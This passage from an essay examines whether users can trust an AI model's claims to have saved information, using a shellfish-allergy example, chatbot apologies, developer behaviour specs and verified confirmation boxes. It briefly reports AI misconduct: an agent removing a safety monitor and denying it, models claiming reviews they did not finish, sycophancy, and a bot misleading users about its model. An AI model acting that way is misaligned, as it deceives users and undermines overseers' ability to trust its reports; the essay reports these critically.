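| There is no memory tool | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| There is a memory tool | 86% | over 99% | 23% |
| She doesn't know, and the assistant is careful | 80% | over 99% | 17% |
| She doesn't know, and the assistant is careless | 40% | 98% | 3% |

When the user can see an entry on the page, the assistant's honesty hardly matters, because she no longer depends on what it says about itself. If the assistant has told her that it saved the allergy but she finds no entry, she should ask again or stop expecting it to remember.

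A stored note still has to reach the model and affect the recipe. If this happens 90 percent of the time (again an assumed figure), a user who relies on the assurance of an assistant with a memory tool has about a 77 percent chance that her next recipe will take the allergy into account. Checking the page raises this to about 90 percent, and further checking won't raise it much more. Even then, the chance that ten recipes all take the note into account is about 35 percent, if the failures are independent. Most recipes don't contain shellfish anyway, so few of those failures would produce a recipe she can't eat. But someone with a severe allergy still has good reason to mention it again, since doing so takes only a few seconds.

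### When the assistant says sorry

If the assistant does suggest prawns, and the user complains, it will probably apologise. Between people, an apology can repair trust after a broken promise, but Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot's apology can't. In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that its wrong answer the other day had cost him $130. Copilot had no details of the mistake, but it replied that it was "really sorry" and that his trust was important to it, and asked what the topic had been.

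Magnus and colleagues begin with Nick Smith's account of a *categorical apology*, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features, including accepting responsibility, having the standing to take the blame, committing oneself to reform, and feeling sorrow or guilt. At the other extreme is a *rote apology*, such as a bank's recorded message apologising for the delay. Magnus and colleagues place chatbots near this extreme. But Smith offers his list as an ideal, and many sincere human apologies fall short of it. The comparison therefore shows only that chatbots can't give the best kind of apology.

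Magnus and colleagues also argue that chatbots can't apologise at all. Apologising is an act, and being able to state facts doesn't guarantee being able to perform it. It also requires attitudes about oneself. Someone who hears another person say "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry, not that she is angry herself, so a model doesn't acquire first-person beliefs just by learning from text in which people say "I". Finally, an apology works between parties who recognise each other as moral agents and can deliberately change how they behave. Magnus and colleagues observe that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, with or without good grounds. A person who did that might be trying to smooth things over but wouldn't be sincerely sorry.

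They think Mallory's make-believe defence of chatbot assertions doesn't help here. A friend may tell you to find Orion's belt and look up from there. Neither of you believes there is a hunter in the sky, but the fiction helps you find real stars. Pretending that a chatbot asserts things can be useful in the same way, because the user learns about trains or recipes. But they argue that pretending it apologises only adds to the story about the chatbot.

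The best reply starts from Magnus and colleagues' concession that a chatbot's apologies would convey information about the world if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and didn't apologise when it had made none. Suppose an assistant says, "I'm sorry. I said I'd saved your allergy, but there is no note." Whether the product has stored the user's allergy is a fact about the world, and it matters to her. If the assistant then saves the note and she can see it on the page, she has a reason to expect better next time, which is a large part of what people want from an apology.

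Magnus and colleagues allow that future chatbots might credibly signal that they will avoid repeating an error, but maintain that they still wouldn't feel remorse or take responsibility. The reply doesn't refute this, but it does show that an apology can restore well-founded reliance, while trust in Baier's sense needs someone who accepts the blame. A company could accept it, since a company can properly be blamed, change the product and pay for the ruined dinner. An automatic message alone wouldn't be enough, because the bank's recording is also made on a company's behalf.

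### What developers say about honesty

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The new version is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

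The new version also covers memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, a model must not claim that something has been stored, deleted or forgotten unless it knows this. It should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred, and it shouldn't treat a one-time request as a lasting preference unless she says so. If she asks how it used information about her, it should answer fully and correctly. A model that followed these rules would avoid many of the errors that Chen and colleagues found, in which memory systems recorded a user's silence as agreement.

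The rule about storage directly covers "I've saved that." "I'll remember" is about the future, but it implies that the assistant can remember, so rules about describing capabilities apply to it. OpenAI (2025) had already asked models to be forthright about their capabilities and actions, especially where a reasonable user might find them surprising or consequential, a year before it added a section entitled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). A promise to remember from an assistant with no memory conflicts with the 2025 rule, even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive.

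The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec let explicit instructions override its ban on lying. In an example that OpenAI marks as compliant, a developer tells a bot built on GPT-4 to hide this from users. When a user asks whether it runs on GPT-4, it answers, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI adds that misleading people like this may break its usage policies, but it relies on those policies for enforcement rather than asking the model to refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version. So someone using a restaurant's assistant may need to know the restaurant's standards as well as OpenAI's.

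Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, is stricter about this. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and this includes white lies. These norms apply to sincere assertions, so a false sentence in a story doesn't break them. A deployer may give Claude another name and have it keep quiet about which model it is, but Claude shouldn't deny being Claude. The constitution covers promises about future action more briefly. Its standards for a conscientious professional include doing what you say you will do and being honest about what you did and didn't do.

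Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. For the user with the allergy, it matters more whether the models live up to either document. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before updating the Spec, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines whether models follow their developers' specifications, describes an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's own rules. Claude models don't always meet their standard either. In Smyth and colleagues' experiments, some of them claimed complete reviews after leaving files unread.

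### Whether a standard can replace a responsible speaker

People often rely on strangers because of a published code. A patient who has never met her nurse can take the nurse's word about a dose, partly because nurses answer to a professional body that can stop them from practising. A developer's standard does not give an assistant's users the same assurance. The nurse's code tells the patient what to expect and adds to a responsibility the nurse already has as a speaker. No professional body can bar an assistant from working, and the company that wrote the standard also decides what happens when a model breaks it.

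A published standard may still bind the company. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the Spec as including public commitments about training intent and deployment constraints, which go beyond behaviour that anyone can directly measure. In Geurts's notation, C(x, y, p), x would be OpenAI, but y would be the public at large and p something like "we train our models to be honest". OpenAI could keep that commitment even if its model falsely told this user that it had recorded her allergy. She would have evidence that the training had failed in her case, but the company wouldn't have broken its word to her about the allergy.

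The standard is more useful to her as evidence. If a developer trains a model on a rule against false claims about storage, and tests whether it follows the rule, she can rely more on "I've saved that". A clear rule also makes it easier to argue that a reply was a fault rather than an unlucky guess. The concession that models don't yet meet the standard weakens her case, because a company that has warned its users can more easily say that they shouldn't have relied on the reply.

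The standard could replace the speaker's own responsibility only if the company extended it to individual assurances. The company could say, "If our assistant tells you that it has saved something, we will treat that as our statement to you." The user would then have an assurance in Moran's sense, from a party that can be held to it. A company would be reckless to offer this for everything a model might write, but it could offer it for a few statements that its own software can check.

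### Records, confirmations and a person to complain to

As the table shows, a page of saved memories gives the user the best evidence, but only if she looks at it. Each entry should show whether she agreed to it, as in Chen and colleagues' ledger. If it also showed the date and the original message, she could settle most doubts in a few seconds.

Confirmations tied to completed actions take less effort. The software could display "Saved: allergic to shellfish" only after the memory store has reported success, in a box that the model can't produce by writing text. In the assumed figures for an assistant with a memory tool, ten of the 70 assurances were false. If the box showed only one false confirmation alongside the 60 true ones, a user who saw it could be 98 percent sure that the note existed, without opening any page. The assurance would also plainly come from the company, whose staff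 chose the words and the conditions for showing them.

This is better than having the model express more doubt. DeVilling points out that a system can be right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident and still mislead people by stating every answer flatly. That is a good reason to hedge a claim about the history of the steam engine. But the model doesn't need to say "I've probably saved your allergy" when the software can check. The wording around the box matters too. Magnus and colleagues mention the proposal that chatbots should avoid first-person pronouns, because these can mislead people about what they are dealing with. "Saved" avoids suggesting that anyone has promised to remember, whereas "I'll remember" without the box could still mislead a user who hadn't learned that only the box counts.

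A confirmation is reliable only at the moment it appears. The user may later delete the note by accident, the company may change its memory system, or the model may fail to use what it receives. A second notice when she next asks for a recipe, such as "Using your saved allergy: shellfish", would show that the note had reached the model. It would also bring the exchange closer to common ground, because she would know that the assistant had the information. She would still need to read the ingredients.

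Naming a person who answers for errors does little to prevent them directly, but it gives users someone who owes them an explanation. A restaurant could put a duty manager's name beside its booking assistant and tell guests that she is responsible for allergy requests. She can read the log, ring the kitchen, and apologise on the restaurant's behalf. The arrangement works only if she has the power to correct the record and change the procedure. Otherwise the restaurant has merely chosen someone to blame. A general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users couldn't offer each of them a person familiar with their case, but it could have an office that investigates complaints about false confirmations and must reply to them. After *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a company may in any case be held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, but a customer with a serious allergy would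 rather have the mistake corrected before dinner than bring a claim afterwards.
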